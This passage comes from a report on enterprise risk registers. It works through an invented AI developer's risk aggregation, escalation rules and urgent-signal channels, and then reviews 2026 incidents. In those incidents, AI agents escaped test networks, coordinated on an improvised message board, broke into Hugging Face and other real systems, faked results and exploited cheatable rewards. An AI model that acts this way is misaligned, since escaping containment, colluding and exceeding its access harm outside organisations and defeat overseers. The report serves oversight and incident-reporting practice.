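The formula can also improve a company's rating when the company takes on more risk. Suppose the company starts a sixth team with a 1% chance of an incident. The chance of at least one incident rises from 16.1% to 17.0%, but the three-point estimate falls from 3.2% to 3.0%, because the new figure lowers the mean of the middle values.

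The three-point method suits several estimates of one risk. If five engineers estimated the same package mirror's chance of failing at 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 10%, then 3.2% would be a reasonable summary, though someone should ask the fifth engineer why their estimate is so much higher. The five teams, however, have estimated five separate exposures, any of which could produce an incident. In Quinn and colleagues' own example of a merged risk, attackers might steal documents from three parts of a business unit, and any of those thefts could also produce an incident.

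The method works better for impact. The cost of a single incident lies between the lowest and highest figures, and the PERT formula gives about $3.7 million. That is close to the $3.1 million or so found by dividing the total expected loss by the chance of an incident. But multiplying the two PERT figures gives an expected loss of about $116,000 a year, less than a quarter of the real total.

Quinn and colleagues do say that formulas should not replace management experience and prudent judgement, and that a manager can adjust the result using knowledge of how teams produced their numbers. A manager who noticed that the 3.2% result is below 10% would presumably reject it, but in a spreadsheet with several hundred rows, nobody may check.

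### When the teams share a cause

The 16.1% figure assumes that the five risks are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose all five teams use the same isolation software to keep their agents off the internet, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that lets every team's agents out. If the teams have already counted this flaw in their estimates, it accounts for all of the customer pilots team's 1% and part of each other team's figure.

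| | Independent risks | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one team has an incident | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Two or more teams do | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| All five do | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected yearly loss | $501,000 | $501,000 |

The chance of at least one incident falls because incidents now bunch together in the same years, leaving more years with none. The chance of several in the same year rises, and the board should now plan for a year in which everything goes wrong, when the company would lose about $19.6 million. If the risks were independent, such a year would be practically impossible, and the chance of losing $19 million or more would be 1 in 50,000.

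On the board's scale, 16.1% is high and 12.7% is medium, so the company would lower its rating on learning that all five teams depend on one piece of software. That is absurd if the board cares about its worst year. A single likelihood can't show both that an incident is less likely and that one flaw could affect all five teams, so the register needs a second row for the shared flaw.

The result changes if the teams left the flaw out of their estimates. An engineer who estimates the chance that an agent will misuse a password may assume that the isolation software works. The flaw is then an additional risk that the five figures don't include, and the chance of at least one incident rises to 17.0%. The risk office has to ask each team what it assumed, because the figures look the same either way.

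Standards Malaysia warns that analysts who trace the paths to a failure can overlook shared components, utility systems and operators, which makes their estimates too optimistic. It recommends flagging interdependencies in the register. It also describes a more thorough technique, cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how the occurrence of each event would change the probability of every other. This takes 90 judgements for ten events and would take 20 for the developer's five. It would be quicker to list the systems that several teams rely on, such as the isolation software, the network rules and the store of passwords, and estimate how often each might fail.

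### Choosing a rule

Companies use several rules to combine ratings, and the developer's numbers give a different answer under each.

| Rule | What it needs | Result | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the worst | Ratings on a common scale | 10%, medium | Stays the same however many smaller risks the company adds |
| Average (three-point estimate) | Several estimates of one risk | 3.2%, low | Can fall when the company adds a risk |
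| Add | Probabilities for the same period | 17%, high | Counts years with two incidents twice; 20 teams at 10% would give 200% |
| Assume independence | The same, and no shared causes | 16.1%, high | Makes simultaneous incidents look almost impossible |
| Simulate | Ranges for costs and a model of shared causes | 12.7%, medium, with the 1% flaw | Looks precise even when the model is wrong |

The simulation in the last row is usually a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer uses random numbers to simulate the coming year many thousands of times. In each simulated year, it first draws whether the isolation software fails. If it does, every team has an incident. If not, the computer draws separately whether each team has an incident, using the part of that team's risk that has other causes. It then picks a cost for each incident from the range the team supplied and adds up the year's losses.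 After 100,000 simulated years, the office can count how many had at least one incident and how many had losses above $10 million.

With five yes-or-no risks and fixed costs, there are only 32 possible combinations of incidents, so the developer can calculate the same results exactly. Simulation becomes worthwhile when costs vary or the links between risks get complicated. It can handle almost any relationship between risks, but someone has to put that relationship into the model. A simulation that omits the shared software will produce the same figure of 1 in 125 million.

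A simulation can also hide the worst cases. Standards Malaysia notes that the technique tends to understate unlikely, severe events, particularly across a large portfolio, and can make decision makers overconfident. The problem comes partly from how the results are summarised. Quinn and colleagues mention value at risk, a measure from finance, as one way to report combined risks to a board. It is the loss that a company will not exceed in a chosen share of years. If the developer's risks are independent, its value at risk is $2 million at a 95% share and $12 million at 99%. A board that saw only the 95% figure wouldn't know about the training team's risk.

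Quinn and colleagues accept that some companies have people with actuarial experience and others will work from a list of high and low ratings. They suggest starting with qualitative ratings and becoming more quantitative as data builds up. That is reasonable, but a company can add five percentages without actuarial experience. When the probabilities are small, the sum is only slightly too high (17% against 16.1% here), and the error is on the cautious side. If the teams' estimates are right, the combined probability lies between the largest estimate and the sum.

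The office can also use the range to check whether the choice of rule matters. On the developer's five-band template, the whole range from 10% to 17% is in band 3, so the office can record a combined likelihood of 3 without determining how independent the risks are. An impact of about $3 million is in band 4. On the board's shorter scale, the same range includes both medium and high, so the office should show the board the percentages.

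The shared flaw gets its own row, with a 1% likelihood (band 2) and a cost of $19.6 million (band 5). The row should include a note that the teams' figures already contain this 1%, so that no one counts it twice.

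## Deciding what enters the enterprise register and what returns to teams

The risk office at the invented developer now has two rows it could send to executives. E-1 is the merged risk of an agent entering another organisation's system, and E-2 is the new row for a flaw in the shared isolation software. The five teams also have several dozen other risks between them. If the office sends all of these to executives too, the enterprise register will be as long as the team registers put together.

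### When a risk should move up

Escalation usually means passing a risk to a higher level because the lower one lacks the authority or means to decide on it. NIST divides this into escalation and elevation in IR 8286B, last updated in February 2025.

NIST uses "escalation" when a risk crosses a threshold and needs more attention from more senior people. For example, the risk may have gone more than two fiscal periods without adequate treatment, or its exposure may be likely to end up well above the first estimate. "Elevation" means having someone more senior decide how to respond, because the risk is especially sensitive or critical. NIST's examples are a risk with more than $1 million of exposure and a risk to a particularly important application.

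Suppose the internal tools team leaves its stale credentials in place for three quarters. After an escalation in NIST's sense, an executive asks the team why, and the team still has to fix the problem. After an elevation, the team can no longer choose to accept the risk. NIST describes both as a transfer of risk owner, which blurs the distinction a little, because an executive can watch a risk more closely without taking it over. The register should show which has happened, or the team may stop work on a risk it wrongly believes it has handed over. The rest of this section uses "escalation" for both.

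*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, HM Treasury's guidance for UK government departments and public bodies, says public bodies should escalate risks to their departments in good time, "based on agreed criteria", but doesn't list any criteria. It deliberately explains what organisations should do and why, and leaves them to work out how. The June 2025 text refers readers to separate guides on risk appetite and risk reporting, but according to a notice now on its download page, officials have deleted those guides as out of date.

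So each organisation has to write its own criteria. The developer uses these five, any one of which is enough:

| Reason to escalate | The developer's test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The risk is above the limit that leaders have set, or could cost over $1 million | Training team: a 2% chance of losing $12 million |
| Several teams share it | Two or more teams have the same risk or rely on the same weak system | The isolation software |
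| No team can fix it | The fix needs authority or money that the team doesn't have | A weakness in a pilot customer's own network |
| Speed | Serious harm could arrive before the next quarterly review | An escaped agent, which could do damage within minutes |
| Several objectives | The risk threatens more than one of the company's objectives | A break-in at a customer, which would cost both money and trust |

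The size test uses the possible loss because a test based on exposure alone would miss too much. NIST defines exposure as the expected loss, and even the whole of E-1, at $501,000 a year, is less than the $1 million in NIST's example.

Quinn and colleagues give reasons for some of the other tests. Leaders who can see that several teams share a risk may be able to address it with one central fix. A risk that affects several objectives may deserve a higher priority than one that affects only one. They also suggest considering a risk's velocity, or how quickly it takes effect, when judging its severity. Sometimes no combination of safeguards will bring a risk within its tolerance, or the safeguards would cost more than the system justifies. The people who run the system then have to discuss the risk with whoever can change the tolerance, and the outcome may help other teams with the same problem.

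The office should merge related risks before it drops small ones. Quinn and colleagues expect risk managers to leave out risks that are too rare or too minor for the next level's register. The product team's risk, with an expected loss of $1,000 a year, would be dropped first, but it raises the chance of an incident somewhere in the company by up to two percentage points. HM Treasury similarly warns that risks that seem insignificant alone can cause great damage when they interact with other events.

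Escalating too many risks is also a problem, because executives who receive forty a quarter will not read them carefully. NIST doesn't want every decision about a single system to reach top leaders. It suggests treating many lower-level decisions as provisional, so that teams can act now and leaders can change the decisions later if they see a wider effect. It also wants the organisation to define what each role may approve. For instance, the owner of a low-impact system might approve its safeguards alone, while systems that could cause more harm would get more oversight.

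### Choosing the top risks and changing ratings

Taking the ten highest-rated rows of the enterprise register is a poor way to choose the enterprise risk profile. NIST keeps priority and exposure in separate columns because the risk with the highest exposure isn't always the highest priority. For example, a company preparing for a merger might give a security weakness higher priority because its discovery could lower the company's price. HM Treasury defines a principal risk as one risk, or a combination of risks, that can seriously affect an organisation's performance or reputation. A merged risk like E-1 can therefore qualify even if none of its parts would.

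E-2 is less likely than E-1 and has a smaller expected loss, but it could cost $19.6 million in a single year. Quinn and colleagues say that exceeding an organisation's risk appetite is rarely catastrophic, but exceeding its risk capacity, the most risk it can endure, can threaten its existence. If the developer could not survive a $15 million loss, E-2 belongs at the top of the profile despite its 1% likelihood.

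Quinn and colleagues' sample profile lists each risk under the objective it threatens. Each entry shows the previous, current and expected residual ratings, the current and proposed responses, and the owner. This lets a board see whether a risk is getting worse and what management wants to do about it.

Leaders may disagree with a team's rating. Quinn and colleagues allow senior risk officials to add their own judgement of likelihood and impact, and regard this as an opportunity to discuss and resolve the difference with the original risk managers. HM Treasury wants organisations to record the outcome of an evaluation, communicate it and validate it at the appropriate level, but this requirement doesn't specify what the record should contain.

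Suppose an executive at the developer thinks the evaluations team's 10% is too high, because it is based on only ten rehearsals, and wants to change it to 4%, which would put all five teams under 5%. She is right that the evidence is thin. If staff really failed to stop 4% of attacks, they would still fail at least once in about a third of sets of ten rehearsals. But if they failed to stop 25%, they would fail once or not at all in about a quarter of such sets. The rehearsals are compatible with either figure, so they don't justify choosing the lower one, and the team should do more of them.

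If the executive changes the rating anyway, the register should keep both figures, with her name, the date, her reasons and the team's reply. It would also be sensible to let executives raise a rating on their own but require the risk office's agreement to lower one, since an executive with a product to launch has a motive to lower it. If her real reason is that the company has more urgent problems, she should change the risk's priority without changing its likelihood.

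### Comparing the leaders' list with the teams' entries

Escalation only brings up risks that a team has noticed. To find the others, leaders start from the company's objectives, list what could prevent each one, and ask the risk office to look for matching entries in the team registers. They should write their list before reading those registers, or they will probably repeat what the teams wrote.

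HM Treasury advises against describing a risk as the opposite of an objective. "Failure to keep customers' trust" gives the office nothing to search for, while "an agent deletes a customer's files" does. Here is part of the developer's comparison:

| Risk on the leaders' list | Matching team entry |
|---|---|
| An agent enters another organisation's system | Five entries, merged as E-1 |
| A supplier cuts off the company's computing power | None |
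| Someone steals a model | One, from the evaluations team |
| None | Backups keep customers' data for a year after the contract requires its deletion (customer pilots team, rated high) |

The entry on computing power may be missing because nobody is managing the risk, which would be the worst case. The finance department may also be managing it through the supplier's contract without keeping a register, or a team may have recorded it in words that the office didn't recognise. The leaders' worry could also be out of date, if the company has since signed up a second supplier. To find out, the office can ask who would act if the supplier cut the company off tomorrow, and what they would do. Anyone with a good answer should put it in a register, but if nobody has a good answer, leaders need to appoint an owner for the risk.

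The backups are the opposite case, a serious team risk with no corresponding entry in the enterprise register. The leaders may have missed it, or their list of objectives may be incomplete. Quinn and colleagues say that a risk which affects no objective is unlikely to be a priority, but that is only safe to assume if the organisation has listed all its objectives, and the developer's leaders forgot to include keeping to contracts. Alternatively, the team may have rated the risk by its effect on the team. A dispute that would end a pilot project might cost the company very little. If so, the team should keep the risk and the office should note why it didn't go further.

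A match can also be misleading. The evaluations team has an entry for model theft because it tests what a thief could do with a stolen model, but it doesn't run the servers where the company stores its models. The people who run those servers have no entry for it. The office therefore has to check that the team with the matching entry can act on the risk. Internal audit can later test a sample of these matches.

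### Who owns a merged risk

E-1 still has no owner. Quinn and colleagues want the owner of a merged risk to be someone at the higher level who has authority over it and stays constantly informed about it. They suggest the register should list the owner's role and name, and the organisation should review the choice of owner regularly, perhaps every month, because merging risks can change what the owner has to do.

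At the developer, the chief technology officer manages four of the five teams, and the head of sales manages customer pilots. The chief technology officer knows the most about agents but can't own E-1 without the authority to order the pilots team to disconnect one. The head of the central risk office can't own it either, because NIST says that chief risk officers and internal auditors may have a stake in monitoring a risk but aren't its owners. The chief operating officer manages both the chief technology officer and the head of sales, so she becomes the owner. The company could instead have given the chief technology officer written authority over every agent's network access, including in the pilots, so that someone with more expertise made the decisions.

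The five team owners keep their risks when the office merges them. The head of training infrastructure still owns MT-7 and must keep the package mirror safe. The chief operating officer is responsible for the total, for anything the teams share, and for deciding which route to fund first. NIST suggests that further contacts can go in the notes of the risk detail record. That is fine for people who only need to know about the risk, but the five team owners have to act on it, so the enterprise row should name each of them next to their task. Otherwise each level may assume that the other is dealing with the risk.

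The chief operating officer also owns E-2, although the internal tools team runs the isolation software. NIST distinguishes the owner of a system from the owner of its risk. In its example, a cloud provider runs an application, while the business unit whose data is in it owns the risk. The internal tools team can decide how to repair the software, but if the repair means stopping every agent for a day, the chief operating officer has to decide whether it is worth the interruption.

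### Dividing a limit among the teams

The board now sets a limit for E-1: the chance that any of the company's agents enters another organisation's system without authorisation must stay under 5% a year. The five teams' combined chance is between 10% and 17%. Giving each team the same 5% limit would not ensure that the company meets it. Only the evaluations team would have to change, because the other four are already under 5%. Even if the evaluations team stopped all its tests, the other four teams' figures would add up to 7%. If every team ran right at 5%, the company's total could be as high as 25%.

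The combined chance can't exceed the sum of the teams' chances. So if the team limits add up to 5% and every team stays within its own, the company will stay within the board's limit, however the risks are related. The simplest division is 1% for each team. The company could instead cut every team's current figure by about 70%.

Such limits can be stricter than necessary, by an amount that depends on what the teams have in common. If their risks were independent, each team could have a 1.02% risk before the company's total reached 5%, so a 1% limit would be only slightly too strict. If every incident came from one shared flaw that affected all the teams at once, each team could have a 5% risk and the company's total would still be 5%. Limits of 1% would then hold the company to a fifth of the risk that the board is willing to take.

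The developer can avoid some of this by dividing the limit by cause. If each team's figure includes the 1% chance of a flaw in the isolation software, that 1% counts against the limit only once, leaving 4% for incidents that teams cause in other ways. The training, product and internal tools teams each have 1% from other causes, the customer pilots team has none, and the evaluations team has 9%. If the evaluations team cuts that 9% to 1%, the company meets the limit without changes from any other team.

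| Team | Chance now | Equal limits | Proportional limits | Limits by cause (including the shared 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 2% | 1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Evaluations | 10% | 1% | 2.9% | 2% |
| Product | 2% | 1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Internal tools | 2% | 1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Customer pilots | 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Sum | 17% | 5% | 5% | 9%, or 5% with the shared flaw counted once |

Dividing by cause is the best choice here, but it gives teams a reason to blame the shared software for risks of their own. A team that moves half a percentage point from "our mistakes" to "the isolation software" makes its own task easier. The chief operating officer, who owns the shared flaw, should therefore estimate it rather than the teams.

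None of these divisions accounts for cost. A $50,000 mistake by a shopping agent uses up as much of the limit as a $12 million mistake during training. That is reasonable if the board objects to any break-in, but if it mainly wants to avoid a ruinous loss, it also needs a limit on financial losses.

### Sending limits, budgets and decisions back

The evaluations team could meet its new limit by cutting its runs from 2,000 a year to 200, which would lower its chance of a break-in to roughly 1%. But the company would then know much less about what its new models can do, and the board would have reduced one risk by increasing others. Quinn and colleagues advise senior managers to check whether their limits are too strict and whether the organisation is taking enough risk to get the benefits it wants.

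The alternative is a separate test network with no route to the internet, which the team estimates would cost $400,000 and reduce the chance of a break-in from its own mistakes from 9% to 1% a year. At $2 million per break-in, the expected loss would fall from $180,000 a year to $20,000, so the network would pay for itself in two and a half years. Quinn and colleagues recommend this kind of before-and-after calculation but warn against giving leaders a single number. The board should also know that the 9% estimate could be badly wrong.

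Leaders who see all the registers together may find that several teams are paying separately for the same safeguard. Quinn and colleagues suggest funding it centrally where that saves money. At the developer, the isolation software is an obvious candidate for central funding.

The new network will take six months to build. When an organisation implicitly accepts a risk during such a delay, NIST treats this as a temporary change in tolerance, so the board's actual limit is about 13% until the network is ready. The board should record that figure with an end date, because teams will learn to ignore limits if everyone knows the company is exceeding its 5% limit.

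The chief operating officer decides that, until then, the evaluations team will run only the hacking tests that the safety framework requires. She also settles the differences between the teams' responses, as Quinn and colleagues expect leaders to do when some teams mitigate a risk and others accept it. The product team may accept its remaining risk, and its provisional decision becomes final.

HM Treasury wants risk communication to help people understand why particular actions are necessary. The evaluations team should therefore see the calculation when it is told about its limit, its budget and the temporary cut in tests. If it hears only about the cut, it may reasonably conclude that it lost most of its work because it reported honestly, and its estimate next year will be lower.

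Nobody can observe a 1% yearly chance directly, so the team also needs its limit translated into things it can measure. The risk office can do this with measures such as the number of runs, the number of attempts to reach an outside address, and how long staff take to cut the connection in a rehearsal. Quinn and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, which give advance warning of trouble, from lagging ones, which show what has already happened. They accept that a team can wait until its next regular report to mention a leading indicator that has crossed its limit. They want the team to tell the people concerned sooner if a lagging indicator has crossed its limit, because the team has then already exceeded its tolerance.

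## Reporting new and urgent risks outside the regular cycle

The invented developer's risk office reviews the team registers every thirteen weeks. If a warning sign is equally likely to appear at any point between two reviews, an average of six and a half weeks will pass before anyone outside the team looks at it. If harm follows two weeks after the sign, the review will come before the harm in only about 15% of cases (2 in 13).

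A regular review also tends to miss new risks, because a team updating its register goes through the rows it already has. Unwelcome risks can be left out too. The person who fills in the register often works for the manager whose launch a reported risk would delay, and a quarterly cycle gives them both time to decide that it isn't a risk.

More frequent reviews would help only a little. Weekly reviews would cut the average wait to half a week, but each team would have to fill in its register 52 times a year and would soon start copying the previous week's answers. Quinn and colleagues suggest reviewing priorities when the main risk committee meets, for example every quarter, which suits risks that change slowly. Faster-changing risks need channels that staff can use on any day.

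### Five channels

| Channel | Example at the developer | Who hears first | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Another AI company announces that its agents escaped a test network | Risk office | Ask all five teams to check for the same weakness |
| Early-warning indicator | Blocked attempts to reach outside addresses rise from 40 a week to 400 | Internal tools team | Investigate and tighten the filter |
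| Incident or near-miss report | A test agent attacks a live machine and staff cut the connection in time | Incident responders | Stop the runs |
| Direct escalation | An engineer sees an agent get around the network filter | Duty executive | Switch off every agent |
| Anonymous report | Someone says a manager lowered a rating before a launch | Internal audit | Open an inquiry and tell the board |

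Horizon scanning means looking ahead and outside the organisation for developments that could become risks. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists consultations with outside experts and research on possible future risks, such as AI systems that do AI research on their own. Scanning is of little use unless someone has to act on the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of findings that led to action. In early April, the company's security team concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were using so many autonomous agents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to product work.

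Early-warning indicators detect changes in systems the company already monitors. According to Quinn and colleagues, a change in an indicator can mean that a known risk has become more likely or more severe, that a new risk has appeared, or that safeguards are failing. The indicator alone doesn't show which. At the developer, a tenfold rise in blocked attempts could come from a more persistent new model, a broken task that leaves agents with nothing else to try, or a change in how the filter counts attempts. Someone has to investigate, and should do so the same day if the agents can do damage within minutes.

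A near miss is an event in which a safeguard or luck prevented harm. Near misses are common enough to learn from. The developer's evaluations team expects about one mistaken attack on a live machine a year, but only about one break-in every ten years. If the team reported only break-ins, it could wait a decade for evidence about its estimate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

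Direct escalation lets an employee report a new or urgent risk straight to someone who can act on it. It only works if that contact is named in advance, answers when called and has the authority to stop the work. The employee's own manager should hear about the risk at the same time, but the employee shouldn't need the manager's permission to report it.

Anonymous reporting is for people who expect retaliation for speaking up. However, investigators can't ask follow-up questions unless the system lets them reply to the reporter, and if only three people attended a meeting, describing it nearly identifies the reporter. A company therefore also needs to protect people who give their names.

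### From a signal to a register entry

Quinn and colleagues intend their register procedures for gathering and reporting information. They leave the immediate response to a particular event, along with its escalation and notification, to the organisation's incident response process.

Many signals need to go to both the incident responders, who handle the event, and the risk register, which records the possibility that it will happen again. Closing an incident should therefore require either a change to a register entry or a written reason for not making one.

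Someone also has to decide where each signal goes. ISO 31050, the guidelines on emerging risk, supplements the general process in ISO 31000 but leaves organisations to choose their own arrangements. The International Risk Governance Council's 2015 guidelines on emerging risks recommend a "conductor" to coordinate the whole process, from making sense of early signals to reviewing the response. The developer gives that job to the head of its risk office.

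Suppose an evaluations engineer sees an agent get around the shared network filter, which is part of the isolation software, seven weeks before the next review. She calls the duty executive, who has to decide whether to stop every agent at the company for a day, at a cost of $60,000 in lost work.

The executive can decide whether to stop the agents before anyone can rate this risk properly. If the isolation software fails for all five teams, the company loses about $19.6 million. Stopping the agents costs $60,000, which is worth paying if it removes more than a 0.3% chance of that loss. Before Tuesday, the register listed the chance of a shared failure as 1% a year, or about 0.003% a day, so stopping would have been a waste of money. The executive now has to judge whether the sighting has made a failure that day more than a hundred times as likely. That seems plausible because an agent has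 just got past the filter, so she stops the agents.

That afternoon, the risk office opens a provisional entry and links it to E-2, the existing row for a flaw in the shared software. The impact stays in band 5, because the sighting doesn't change how severe a failure would be. The office records the likelihood as "2 to 4, provisional", along with the evidence (one sighting), the engineer's name and a review date four weeks away. On that date, the office must confirm the entry, merge it into E-2 or close it with a reason. Without a review date, outdated provisional entries would accumulate in the register.

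A range is better than the middle band here, because a plain 3 would hide how little evidence there is.

The internal tools team repairs the filter. The evaluations team then tells an agent to get past it, and the agent fails in all 300 attempts. The true success rate could still be up to about 1% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of attempts), and a different model might do better. The office lowers the likelihood to 2 but leaves the entry open until the team has tested the next model.

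### How high to set the bar

Executives can't read every signal carefully, but if the company sends them only those with solid evidence, they will miss the early ones, which rarely have such evidence. For example, a developer's staff might send in 200 signals a year, of which four concern serious risks.

| Screening | Signals reaching executives each year | Serious ones among them | Serious ones lost |
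|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Light: passes 90% of serious signals and 10% of the rest | 23 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Strict: passes 60% of serious signals and 2% of the rest | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

With no screening, executives get about four signals a week, nearly all of them harmless, and will probably start to skim them. Light screening sends them 17 more signals a year than strict screening, including 1.2 serious warnings that strict screening would have stopped. They therefore read about 14 extra reports for each additional serious warning, which is worthwhile because a single break-in during an evaluation would cost $2 million.

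The rates in the table are invented, and a real company wouldn't know its own. To estimate them, it has to keep the signals it dismissed and have someone other than the original screener re-examine a sample. Keeping dismissed signals also lets whoever screens a new one find earlier signals about the same system, which matters because three weak signals in two months are stronger evidence than any one of them.

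Anthropic has described both receiving more warning signals than it could handle and wrongly losing some. By the spring of 2026, it was producing training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and problems arose faster than reviewers could deal with them. In April, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them.

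Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss. On its own, this would give the reviewers even more work, so Anthropic is also trying to make the monitors more precise.

A company can require different amounts of evidence for different actions. Reporting a risk should take almost none, and pausing one team's agents for an hour should take only a little more. Waking the chief executive should take much more. People also shouldn't be penalised for false alarms, or they will wait for much more evidence than the policy requires before they report anything.

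### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident and establish its cause, scope, and impact. Afterwards, the company works on longer-term fixes, holds a retrospective "if needed", and checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

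That sequence is reasonable and gives employees a recognised way to report risks. The framework doesn't mention an anonymous option or a register for recording lessons. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, so when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, someone has to work out which plan applies.

The framework does connect incidents to a standing assessment in one place, the model report that OpenAI writes on each of the most capable models it releases. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

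Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more detail on protected reporting. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between recipients. These include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the reporter from retaliation.

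The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. This is useful because directors can see what the company has dismissed. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only when it has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk. The policy doesn't set a deadline for investigations, so a slow one would delay the warning.

The bigger limit is that this channel is for reporting noncompliance, so an engineer who finds a dangerous weakness that breaks no rule would have to report it another way. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports every three to six months. Outside that cycle, it will also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed. That deadline is for informing the public, and executives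 would need to know much sooner.

### How warnings moved in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for most of the warnings.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Not stated |
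| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that the internal service behind the board was no longer under OpenAI's sole control | Took it offline, closed known weaknesses and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | The company had learned of the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
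| 19 July | Responders traced a new alert to the same evaluation | Began stopping it |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the connection, and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had known about the board since 27 June, and another team had known since late May. In its account of May, OpenAI doesn't mention whom that team told.

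The advice on 27 June was about whether to stop one evaluation run. In its report, OpenAI doesn't describe anyone asking what the board meant for the company's other runs. In early July the responders dealt with the weaknesses they had found, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after hacking evaluations resumed. This is roughly what happens when a company responds to an event without also recording the risk of a similar one. OpenAI doesn't say whether the risk of agents escaping or cooperating was in any register before or after the incident.

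A quarterly register might still not have helped. The team made its observation 46 days before the break-in began on 11 July, so a review held every thirteen weeks would have had only about a 50% chance of falling between the two.

On 17 July, OpenAI treated Hugging Face's announcement of the attack as news about a supplier, which was natural because OpenAI was a customer. But OpenAI also had information that its own agents had recently been reaching the internet, and someone who knew this might have asked whether those agents were the attackers.

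Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes the view that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios seems closer to the truth about 27 June, when staff looked at the activity and let it continue. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's bar for acting was too high in general, because the company doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed that month.

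No one has independently checked who knew what. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their remit covered the agents but not OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their findings show how little time the company had. More than 50 agents joined the main message board that agents used in July and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

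After the information reached executives, OpenAI acted on it, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) to its incident response plan. OpenAI's reason is that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate and at what severity, which teams must take part, and who can decide to pause or stop the work.

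These changes match the failures fairly well. A rule that reports of unauthorised cooperation between agents always go to a named decision maker would have covered both the May observation and the June alert. But the May framework already listed employee escalation and automated monitoring as channels, so having channels wasn't enough. The new protocol will need testing with signals that look as unimportant as the June alert did.

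OpenAI took longer to learn of that summer's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Better monitoring could help the company discover such access sooner, but only a firm rule about who must tell outsiders, and how soon, would shorten the delay between discovering it and reporting it.

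Anthropic found its incidents through horizon scanning. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate its own evaluations, and nine days later, on 30 July, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says that in its earlier work on containment and monitoring, it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether this gap was in a risk register.

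The discovery led Anthropic to pause outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. For its own evaluations, it built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor runs continuously, end any that go out of bounds and flag them to a person. Anthropic's published practices don't set a deadline for partners to report these runs to Anthropic, although its contracts may. Without a deadline, a partner could stop a dangerous run and fix its own network while Anthropic's other partners remain exposed to the same problem.

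## What audits and investigations have found

A risk that a team can see may fail to influence the organisation's leaders because nobody recorded it, because it was lost before it reached them, or because they knew about it and didn't act. The lost risks include ones that people mentioned to a colleague or a boss but that never entered the enterprise register. For example, in June 2026 OpenAI's responders knew that its agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not.

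Better registers help when teams don't record risks, but they do little when executives already read the registers and don't act on them.

Most of the public evidence comes from audits of government bodies, UN organisations and banks. A few disaster investigations add detail about who knew what.

### Who examined what

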